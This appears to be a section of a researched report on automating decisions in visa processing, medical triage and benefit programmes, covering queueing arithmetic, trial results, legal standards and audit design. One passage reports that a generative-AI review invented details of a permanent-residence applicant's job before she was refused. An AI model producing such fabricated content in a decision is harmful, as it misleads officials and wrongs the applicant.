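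IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports the department's best-known result, that officers can assess eligibility 87% faster on routine files. If this means 87% less time, a ten-minute assessment would take about 80 seconds. Applicants do not necessarily wait 87% less, because the file may still have to queue for an officer to check admissibility. The figure does not apply to complex files.

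Automation may also save little time per file. An immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes reviewing each temporary application. Even so, saving a minute and a half on each of a million files would free up 25,000 hours.

IRCC used machine learning to find patterns in officers' past decisions, then turned those patterns into fixed "if-then" rules, which its experts vet. IRCC's first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that this automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. IRCC considers systems that keep learning generally unsuitable for such decisions because their logic can be difficult to explain or reproduce. Fixed rules are easier to check, but if officers used to refuse a group unfairly, rules based on their decisions will seldom give that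 group a quick approval.

Britain scrapped a visa-sorting algorithm in 2020 after critics said it created a fast lane for people from majority-white countries, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. In 2022, a Canadian parliamentary committee found that racial bias contributed to low study-permit approval rates among French-speaking Africans, which had dropped to 27%. Nobody has carried out a comparable independent review of the newer sorting system.

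IRCC has a useful safeguard against false grants: an officer fully reviews a percentage of the files that the software has selected for approval. If officers refused, say, 8% of these files, either the software was approving too many people or officers were refusing people who qualified. A careful third decision on the disputed files would show which. The check does not cover files that the software did not select. IRCC trains officers not to treat these as likely refusals, but training alone doesn't show whether they follow the advice.

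Applicants can't easily tell how the software handled their files either. *Is This Not Enough?*, the University of Toronto study that compared the department's assessment with Reddit posts, found that applicants try to work out the system from one another's results, guessing at the bank balance or property they need. IRCC publishes assessments of its software, but these don't explain what happened to an individual file. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting was involved, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified a file. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider.

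The ban on automatic refusals also depends on how officers use other software. IRCC does not allow them to use generative AI when deciding applications. But in March the Toronto Star reported that an applicant for permanent residence was refused after a review that used generative AI had invented details of her job.

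## Results in medical triage

Most hospital triage software only ranks patients in the queue. A wrong ranking delays a patient's care, and a delay of a few hours can harm a stroke patient as much as a refusal of care. Some newer systems also discharge low-risk patients before a doctor has seen them.

### Sorting moves waiting from some patients to others

Suppose scans arrive at random for one radiologist, who takes an average of one unit of time to read each and is busy 90% of the time. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the average wait is 9 units. Now suppose software flags 20% of the scans as urgent, and the radiologist reads those first, after finishing the current scan.

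Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the new waits. A scan that has just arrived waits an average of 0.9 units for the one in hand. A flagged scan then waits only behind other flagged scans, which take up 18% of the radiologist's time. An unflagged scan waits behind everything already in the queue and behind any flagged scans that arrive later. The average waits are:

- Flagged: 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 1.1 units
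- Not flagged: 0.9 ÷ [(1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.9)] = 11 units

The average across all scans is still 9. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* gives the general rule, Kleinrock's conservation law. If the order of cases changes but the amount of work doesn't, the total waiting time, weighted by how long each case takes, stays the same. Shorter waits for flagged patients therefore mean longer waits for the others.

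The benefit therefore depends on flagging the right people. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Say 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent, and software flags 90 of them along with 110 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 88%. A hospital that looks only at the average wait for urgent patients will see it drop from 9 units to 2.1, but will not notice that the ten urgent patients the software missed wait 11 units, 22% longer than they would have with no sorting.

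The hospital could try to catch those ten by flagging more patients, but each flag would then save less time:

| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 units |
| 20% | 1.1 units | 11 units |
| 50% | 1.6 units | 16 units |
| 80% | 3.2 units | 32 units |

Sorting also saves little time in a quiet department. If the radiologist is busy half the time, the average wait is 1 unit, and flagging a fifth of the scans saves those patients less than half a unit. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, found the same pattern in a more detailed model, with the largest savings in busy, short-staffed clinics. Patients whose scans the algorithm fails to flag also lose the most time in those clinics.

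Triage software can delay patients whose disease it doesn't look for. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 triage devices for medical images, most of which look for a single condition. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) modelled a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and uses software that flags blocked arteries in the brain. Patients with bleeding around the brain, which can also be an emergency, waited longer. Their average delay was under 15 minutes at the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, but rose to about 50 minutes when the software raised many more false alarms. Adding a second program to look for bleeding would help these patients, but people with conditions that neither program detects would wait longer.

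### Clearing cases shortens the queue

Software can instead reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read. If it clears 20% of the scans as normal and no radiologist reads them, the radiologist's load falls from 90% to 72% of capacity. The average wait for the other patients drops from 9 units to 2.6, and no patient waits longer.

The danger is that the software will miss a patient who needs urgent care. If it only sorts scans by urgency, a radiologist eventually reads them all, so that patient is diagnosed late. But nobody reads a scan that the software has cleared. The patient is told that nothing is wrong, and the mistake may not come to light until they get worse.

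### Faster X-ray reports without faster diagnosis

The strongest evidence on sorting comes from the LungIMPACT trial. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software alerted staff to X-rays it considered abnormal so they could report on those first. On the other days it sent no alerts, but staff could still see its findings when they read each X-ray. The trial therefore measured the effect of changing the order in which X-rays were reported, separately from any help the software gave with reading them.

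| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | Software's order |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant, and the software did not affect how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray. Among scans done within two weeks of the X-ray, the median wait was 8 days in both groups.

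The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the time to diagnosis. Even if the whole saving had carried through to diagnosis, patients would have been diagnosed only half a day sooner, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days. The result doesn't rule out a half-day gain, but few hospitals would buy the software for so small a benefit.

Most of the delay came after the X-ray report. In England in April 2025, the median wait was two days for a report on a chest X-ray from primary care and 15 days for a chest CT scan. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. In the trial, 241 scans met that limit on days with prioritisation and 236 on days without. Patients whose reports arrived sooner joined the same CT queue slightly earlier, much as faster asylum refusals sent people to the tribunal sooner.

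In an earlier British trial that used no AI, radiographers read chest X-rays immediately and could also send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of x rays of the chest* (2022) attributes the improvement to rapid progress to CT. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A hospital with a long wait for CT should probably expand its scanning capacity before buying software to reorder X-rays.

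LungIMPACT also shows that early results can be misleading. In 2024, AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported an apparent benefit in the trial's interim data, but the benefit disappeared in the final analysis.

The trial also gives some idea of what would happen if software cleared X-rays by itself. Of the patients in the trial, 558 later received a lung cancer diagnosis:

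| Staff's report | Software's finding | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software found something abnormal in 503 of the 558 X-rays, or 90%. If it had cleared every X-ray it considered normal, it would have cleared 22 people with cancer whose X-rays staff had reported as abnormal. Staff reported 53 X-rays as normal that the software had flagged, and those patients waited nearly three times as long for a diagnosis as patients whose X-rays both had flagged.

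Staff should not necessarily have acted on every flag. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 81% of them. Some of the 53 cancers may also have been impossible to recognise at the time, since the software's "abnormal" label could refer to something unrelated, such as an enlarged heart.

### One radiologist instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested an alternative in which software gave each mammogram a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly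 assigned to the alternative or to standard double reading.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. They are a good test of a faster process because they include the cancers it missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the software passed, but the top of the range was close to that limit.

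The other results were more clearly favourable. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, the software reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%. This is a rare case of automation saving a lot of staff time without an evident loss of accuracy.

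Saving radiologists' time does not necessarily mean that patients get treatment sooner. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, told reporters only that radiologists could use the time for other work, "which might shorten the waiting times for patients", according to AJMC, an American medical publication. That depends on whether hospitals keep the radiologists and whether reading scans is the bottleneck.

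At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so it doesn't show that software can clear mammograms alone. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women that did test this. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with a strategy in which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. The radiologists' work fell by 64%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the strategy also recalled about 15% more women for further tests, which uses up some of the time saved and worries many women who don't have cancer. The count of cancers found at screening also doesn't show how many of the cleared women developed an interval cancer.

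The risk of clearing mammograms automatically depends on where a hospital sets the threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, so a hospital that cleared everything below 10 would have missed about 13% of them with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. More than half of the interval cancers scored below 10 in both versions, so updating the program did not help with the cancers that screening was already missing.

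### Under-triage and over-triage

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency as they arrive, often into five levels. Under-triage means assigning a patient too low a level, and over-triage means assigning too high a level. Wong and Wong (2026) explain in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* that under-triage can delay care for people in danger and that over-triage makes crowding worse.

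The queue with 20% of cases flagged shows why clinicians don't treat these errors equally. Failing to flag an urgent patient adds about ten units to that person's wait, which becomes 11 units instead of 1.1. Wrongly flagging somebody also adds about ten units to other patients' waits, since the total waiting time can't change, but that delay is spread over many people, most of whom can safely wait a little longer. American trauma services have traditionally tried to keep under-triage below 5% while tolerating over-triage of 25% to 35%. Too much over-triage still delays the patients who really are urgent. They wait three times as long if a department marks 80% of its patients as urgent as they would if it marked 20%.

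*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,000 adults at one hospital to an AI-supported system or to one of two established triage scales. Patients assigned to the AI-supported system had 61% lower odds of dying in the emergency department than those assigned to one of these scales, the Manchester Triage System, and their complication rate was 4.4%, compared with 10.3%.

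These differences are too large to accept without a second trial. England's four-hour target actually shortened patients' stays, and the estimated fall in mortality was 14%. The triage study reports that it could not firmly establish causation, and it observed patients for only a short time. If the system saved lives by getting urgent patients treated sooner, a trial at several hospitals should show both shorter waits and lower mortality.

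Researchers have tested language models on many more patients, but only using old records. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the details of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department and compared their answers with the urgency levels that doctors had assigned. The best models chose the same level as the doctors about 62% of the time. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.18 and 0.47. All seven tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

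A model that over-triaged patients could still miss many who needed admission to hospital. When the researchers asked the models which patients to admit, the fast version of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of those whom doctors admitted. Qwen 3 identified 79%, but it would also have admitted about 43% of those whom doctors sent home. A hospital that checked only the triage results could conclude that GPT-5 was erring on the safe side.

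All seven models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. The comparison also treats the doctors' decisions as correct, although staff make mistakes too. In a 2025 study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, nurses at triage correctly predicted 64.8% of hospital admissions, and a machine-learning program predicted 70.8% with slightly better overall accuracy. Adding the nurses' predictions to the program did not improve its performance.

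The mix of test cases can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, published in October 2026, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. But 25 of the 50 invented cases needed emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models recognised emergencies well but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Minor problems are far more common in a real department, so that confusion would affect a larger share of patients there.

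None of these language-model tests changed anyone's care, so they can't show whether patients would be treated sooner.

### Discharging people with suspected skin cancer

The NHS lets software discharge some patients without a doctor's review. A member of staff photographs a suspicious mole or patch of skin through a magnifying lens, and a program called DERM analyses the photo. If DERM classifies the mole or patch as benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. If not, a dermatologist reviews the case.

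The appeal of using AI to triage skin lesions is clear from the figures in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices. Only about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, and 441,000 people were waiting for routine dermatology appointments in July 2024.

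DERM's sensitivity seems to be close to that of dermatologists. It was 94% in one study, compared with 97% for dermatologists working from photographs, and 96% in another, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient. Neither study was designed to prove equivalence. DERM's specificity varied much more. It was 73% in the first study, about the same as for the dermatologists, but only 45% in the second, where the dermatologists reached 77%.

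A specificity of 73% is acceptable here because a false alarm only leads to a dermatologist's review that the patient would have had anyway. It would be intolerable in breast screening, where about 270 of every 1,000 healthy women would be recalled.

A second reader can catch some of the cancers DERM misses. NICE's advisers estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, adding a human review would raise it to about 98%. Of 10,000 urgent referrals, roughly 600 would be cancer, so the number missed would fall from 30 to 12. With a specificity of 73%, DERM would clear about 6,900 people. Second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of its discharges. At that rate, they would send around 3,000 of the 6,900 for further assessment, or about 170 people for each extra cancer found.

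These figures combine results from different studies, so they are only a rough guide. The review is clearly worthwhile if dermatologists have free appointments, but much less clearly so if seeing the extra 3,000 people would delay treatment for others who have cancer.

A quick discharge also leaves many patients waiting elsewhere for care. DERM recognises only a limited range of harmless growths, and somebody whose rash turns out not to be cancer may still need treatment for it. A dermatologist might have diagnosed the rash at the urgent appointment, but after an automatic discharge the patient may have to join the routine queue, where only 63% of people were being seen within the 18-week target. NICE's advisers estimated that DERM could halve the number of eligible cases that dermatologists see on the urgent pathway, but NICE found it unclear whether this would free up time overall.

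NICE therefore approved DERM for only three years, while its maker, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence. NICE requires services to monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and to have a healthcare professional review every patient with black or brown skin. It also wants data on how many cancers DERM finds and how many patients end up in the non-urgent queue. NICE revisited the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged. Skin Analytics says in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that DERM is authorised to make decisions on skin cancer "without oversight". That describes DERM's status as a medical device, and an NHS service using it still has to meet NICE's conditions.

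### Differences between patients and hospitals

NICE requires the extra review because there is so little evidence for people with darker skin. Black patients made up 0% of one of the main DERM studies and 1% of another. Recent company data showed no missed cancers among people with black or brown skin, but the data included few cancers in this group, since Black and Asian people account for less than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses. If DERM had assessed 30 such cancers and missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

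The required review protects patients with darker skin from an untested program, but it also makes them wait for a person while others get an answer from software. According to Skin Analytics, they already end up on non-urgent lists more often than white patients, partly because clinicians are less accurate at judging darker skin. Services could reduce this unfairness by doing the required reviews first. They would also need to check that the reviewers are better than the software for these patients, which nobody has yet shown.

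Performance varies by medical problem too. In the Greek study, the model that was best at choosing a clinic did well with eye patients and children, whom it could often assign from the complaint or age alone. It did badly at identifying patients for the resuscitation room, where a mistake is most dangerous. A hospital could reasonably let such a model suggest the eye clinic long before letting it decide who can wait.

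In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (2026), Narang, Addo and colleagues showed a language model pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 children's visits and asked which child needed care more urgently. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the difference in urgency was larger. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes a similar test on adults, in which a different model was right 88% of the time and a doctor 86%. The models and the pairs differed, so the gap doesn't prove that children are harder to assess, but a children's hospital should not rely on the adult result.

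Results also depend on the imaging equipment. In the Spanish breast screening study, the software raised both the cancer detection rate and the recall rate with ordinary digital mammograms, but both stayed about the same with three-dimensional ones.

Even if a program is equally sensitive and specific everywhere, the number of false alarms for each cancer it flags depends on how common the disease is. In LungIMPACT, 0.38% of patients at University College London Hospital had lung cancer, compared with about 0.7% in Leicester. A program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would raise about 58 false alarms for every cancer it flagged in London, and about 32 in Leicester. Radiologists in London would have more reason to start ignoring the flags, and if they did, patients with cancer would lose the benefit of being flagged.

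## Setting an acceptable error rate and checking that it holds

NICE allowed DERM to discharge patients only if NHS services kept checking its accuracy. Any office that automates decisions likewise needs to settle in advance how many mistakes it will tolerate and how it will find out if there are more.

### Five possible standards

In the earlier example, staff took eight months to decide a claim and wrongly refused 10% of entitled applicants. Software that decided in one month broke even with staff at a wrongful refusal rate of 23%. Suppose the office can choose between three programs that each decide in one month. Program A wrongly refuses 12% of entitled applicants and Program C wrongly refuses 20%, with errors spread evenly across applicants in both cases. Program B wrongly refuses 8% of entitled applicants overall, but 90% of those whose medical records are under another name.

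| Standard | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than staff | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| At most 3 points worse than staff | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Fixed ceiling of 5% | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Less total harm than staff | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ceiling of 15% in every group | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

The standard "no worse than staff" is easy to defend in public, but it ignores speed. It rules out Program A, even though that program would cut the expected harm to an entitled applicant from 12.4 months of waiting to about 7. It also permits very inaccurate software in offices where staff are just as inaccurate, and many offices don't know how accurate their staff are. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, acknowledge that testing only the AI favours the existing process, however bad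 it is. They suggest that an office with no figures for its staff could collect them during the pilot.

A margin allows a somewhat higher error rate in exchange for speed. The Swedish breast screening trial used one when it accepted up to 20% more interval cancers. Applying the margin repeatedly is dangerous because the increases add up. If each new version may be 3 percentage points worse than the last, four updates can raise an office's error rate from 10% to 22% without any version failing the check. The office should therefore compare every version with the original staff error rate.

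A fixed ceiling on the error rate fits Dworkin's argument for a minimum level of protection. Brazil's audit court applied one when it judged that both the software and the staff wrongly refused claims too often. But an office whose staff also exceed the ceiling can't stop deciding claims. Unless the ceiling comes with a remedy, such as money for more examiners, the slow process will continue by default, even if it is the worst one available.

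The most permissive standard requires only that a program cause less total harm than the staff do. It accepts Program C, which doubles the number of wrongful refusals, and it doesn't detect what Program B does to Joan. Of the five standards, only the ceiling for every group rejects Program B while accepting Program A. An office can also set separate ceilings for false denials and false grants, so that a program can't meet both by approving or refusing everyone. But each extra ceiling adds another chance to fail by bad luck. If a good program has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

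A sensible combination is to set a few ceilings that exclude intolerable results, and then choose whichever remaining process does the least total harm.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts use a standard of the weighing kind to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, but he argued that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled him to one first. The Supreme Court's 1976 opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), weighs three factors:

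- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much a further safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would use.

Suppose every 100 hearings would prevent 3 wrongful cut-offs, each of which would leave someone without income for a year. Together, the hearings would prevent 36 months without income. On this reasoning, they are worth requiring if each adds less than about a third of a month of waiting.

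The Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two, without putting numbers on the factors. It thought people on disability benefits needed uninterrupted payments less than people on welfare did, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty and people who win their appeals get back pay. It accepted that a final decision took over a year and that the hardship could be significant. On the risk of error, it trusted doctors' written reports and noted that recipients could see their files and reply before payments stopped. The two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, but the Court gave these figures limited weight because people could add new evidence on appeal. On cost, it said money spent protecting the undeserving might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

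Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. Back pay would not have undone those losses. Kubitschek, in *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings*, also disputes the Court's factual assumptions about how the disability programme worked.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, the best-known criticism of the test, Mashaw argues that it focuses on technique and neglects questions of value. Courts applying it consider how to reduce mistakes at a reasonable cost without first deciding what fair procedure is for. If fair procedure is partly meant to protect dignity, then even a correct refusal wrongs the claimant when software gives no intelligible reason for it, and a lower error rate would not fix that.

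The test is also based on averages. The Court said that the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedure. That is reasonable when exceptions are scattered, but much less reassuring when a program fails every member of a small group.

Automation particularly affects the second factor. Parkin's *Adaptable Due Process* (2012) argues that changed circumstances, including automated cut-offs that recipients struggle to challenge, may require courts to weigh the factors again. Ho and colleagues point out that nobody can weigh the risk of error without measuring it, and conclude that adopting AI without testing it probably violates due process. They cite Michigan, where an automated system accused nearly 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. A court found that using the untested system violated the state constitution.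 But keeping a process that relies on people is no defence if it doesn't work. In Missouri, which they also cite, a federal court ordered improvements because the SNAP office was so short of staff that people lost benefits for missing interviews they could not arrange.

### Standards already in use

American benefit programmes have had numerical standards for decades. These standards apply to the agency's results, so an agency that automates still has to meet them.

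| Programme | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, 93% within 35 | 75% of audited decisions must pass |
| Unemployment appeals | 60% within 30 days, 80% within 45 | – |
| SNAP | 30 days, or 7 in urgent cases | Payment error rate below 6% to avoid sharing costs from late 2027 |
| Disability, first decision | State average of no more than 49.5 or 57.9 days, depending on the benefit | At least 90.6% |

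The unemployment payment deadlines, which FindLaw reproduces, are for claims within one state. The 14-day limit applies where the law makes people wait a week before benefits begin. The figures for appeals come from the federal regulations on eCFR.

States often miss the accuracy standard for unemployment decisions, which requires 75% of decisions to pass an audit. A decision passes if it scores at least 95 out of 100 for finding the facts, applying the law and explaining the result. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met the standard only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019. When claims surged during the pandemic, the share of first payments made on time fell from about 90% to nearly 50%, and the share of decisions passing the audit fell from over 80% to below 60%. An overwhelmed office can become slower and less accurate at the same time, so a standard for one does not necessarily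 replace a standard for the other.

The disability standard comes closest to a legal limit on mistakes. The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.1643. Performance accuracy standard* counts a case as an error if reviewers have to return it, even when the missing evidence would not change the result. The target is 97% accuracy by this measure, which the agency expects to mean that 99% of decisions are right. The minimum is 90.6%. If a state falls below the minimum, the agency's *§ 404.1641. Standards of performance* allows the federal government to take over some or all of the state's work.

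A 99% accuracy target seems inconsistent with the finding that an applicant's success often depends on the examiner. The likely explanation is that reviewers check whether the evidence in the file supports the decision, and in a borderline case the same evidence may support either result. A maximum error rate therefore means little until the office has said who will judge the decisions and on what evidence.

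The time limits have had less effect. The GPO (2011) edition of the regulations gives targets of 37 and 43 days for the two disability benefits, and the minimum standards are in the table. The average claim took 238 days in the 2024 fiscal year, which is far over the limits even allowing for time in local offices, which they don't cover.

### Penalising one kind of mistake

SNAP is an example of a program in which only some mistakes cost money. The federal government pays for the food benefits themselves, but a 2025 law will make states contribute from October 2027, depending on their payment error rates. According to Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025), a state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6%, 5% of the benefits if it is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more.

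Missouri had an error rate of 8.7% and pays out about $1.5 billion a year, so it could owe $150 million, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Suppose $150 million of a similar state's benefits goes to households with irregular wages, and the state gets 30% of that money wrong. If it refused all those households, its error rate would fall to 6.3% and its bill to $67.5 million. It would save over $80 million by withholding benefits that were mostly correct. The wrongful refusals wouldn't raise its error rate, because the rate leaves out households that get nothing.

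The federal government does measure how often benefits are improperly denied or cut off, and it counts paperwork errors. The rate rose from 34% in 2019 to 43.8% in 2024, but states face no penalty for a high rate. FRAC adds that Congress ended performance bonuses for states in 2018, which removed their reward for keeping benefits accessible.

States seem to be responding as expected. Kansas told The Beacon (2026) that it was strengthening its verification of claims, among other measures, to avoid the new costs. CBPP, a think tank that wants Congress to delay the charges, reports that SNAP lost more than 4 million people, or 10%, between July 2025 and March 2026. In Arizona the number of cases halved in 13 months. The same law tightened eligibility, so some of this fall would have happened without the charges. But CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food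 Assistance* says the decline in some states exceeds what those changes would explain. The latest national figure for improper refusals predates the law, so it can't show how many of the households no longer on SNAP were entitled to it.

The penalty may not reduce payment errors. FRAC (2026) argues that excessive verification slows an office down, and that backlogs lead it to pay people based on outdated information. CBPP notes that the same law was due to cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% in October 2026, which would leave states less money for examiners.

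The thresholds also cause problems. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) find that luck alone will make states' bills vary considerably from year to year. A state whose true error rate was exactly 6% would have a measured rate above that threshold about half the time, and a state of Missouri's size would then owe $75 million. States with rates of at least 13.34% get an extra year or more before they pay, so for a time a state at 13.4% is better off than one at 10%.

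Overpayments made up 9.28 points of the 10.62% national SNAP error rate in 2025, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. But a government that charges states for overpayments should also charge them for false denials and late decisions, roughly in proportion to the harm each does. The charge should rise gradually with the error rate, so that a tenth of a point never determines whether a state owes $75 million. Otherwise, states will save the most money by buying software that refuses as many applicants of uncertain eligibility as possible.

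### What the law requires of automated decisions

None of the main laws and policies on automated decisions sets a maximum error rate.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including many uses in benefits, asylum and emergency triage | An appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare; human oversight; monitoring |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Prohibited unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and then subject to safeguards |
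| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Much the same decisions | Generally allowed if people are told and can respond, get human intervention and contest the result |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Federal decisions that software makes or helps to make | A published impact assessment, testing and monitoring; a human final decision at the two highest of four impact levels |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies' high-impact AI | Testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal |

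The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act also isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Software like the Brazilian pension system might therefore not be covered in Europe, although Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, would still apply.

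Article 22 can also apply to some decision support. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Britain relaxed its version of the article in February 2026, but kept stricter limits for sensitive information such as health records. Those limits would apply to the evidence for Joan's claim.

Canada's directive, last amended in June 2025, sets stricter requirements for decisions with higher stakes, so an agency that rates the stakes as low can end up with light requirements. The immigration department, for example, considers that visa refusals have little or no effect on people's rights. The American memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. It binds only federal agencies, but states run SNAP and unemployment benefits.

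A single numerical limit in these laws would make little sense, since they cover everything from visitor visas to stroke patients. But words like "appropriate" let each office choose its own limit, and if the office never writes one down, no one can check whether it has been met. Legislators could instead require every office to publish its limits for false denials and false grants before it starts automating decisions, and to publish its results regularly afterward.

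### Testing in stages

The first step is a parallel run, in which the software decides real cases but only the staff's decisions take effect. Reviewers make reference decisions on a sample. This can reveal faults before they hurt anybody, but not how staff will behave once they have the software or how applicants will react to its letters.

In 1989 the American tax agency, the IRS, tested a program that guided telephone staff through the questions to ask taxpayers. According to Ho and colleagues, early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. GAO then found that the agency had not considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all, so nobody could say what had caused the improvement. The White House budget office refused further funding until the agency did more tests.

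The second step is a staged release, in which the software decides perhaps 5% of claims, then 25%, then all that are suitable. If an office receives 20,000 claims a month, a fault that affects 1% of claimants will reach about 10 people a month in the first stage and 200 at full scale. The office should choose the claims at random so that it can fairly compare their waits and outcomes with those of claims decided by staff. Even after a good first month, it should keep enough examiners to take the work back, because without them it has no practical way to stop using the software.

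Random audits continue for as long as the software is in use. Suppose reviewers check 400 decisions a month and expect 10% to be wrong. Chance alone will make the monthly result vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

An alarm threshold of 13% is two standard deviations above the expected rate, so it will trigger a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true error rate rises to 15%, the standard deviation becomes 1.8 points and the threshold is 1.1 standard deviations below the true rate. The audit will then detect the rise in the first month about 87% of the time, and will miss it two months in a row less than 2% of the time.

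| Alarm level | False alarms, per month | Detects a rise to 12% | Detects a rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | 50% | 95% |
| 13% | 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 14% | 0.4% | 11% | 71% |

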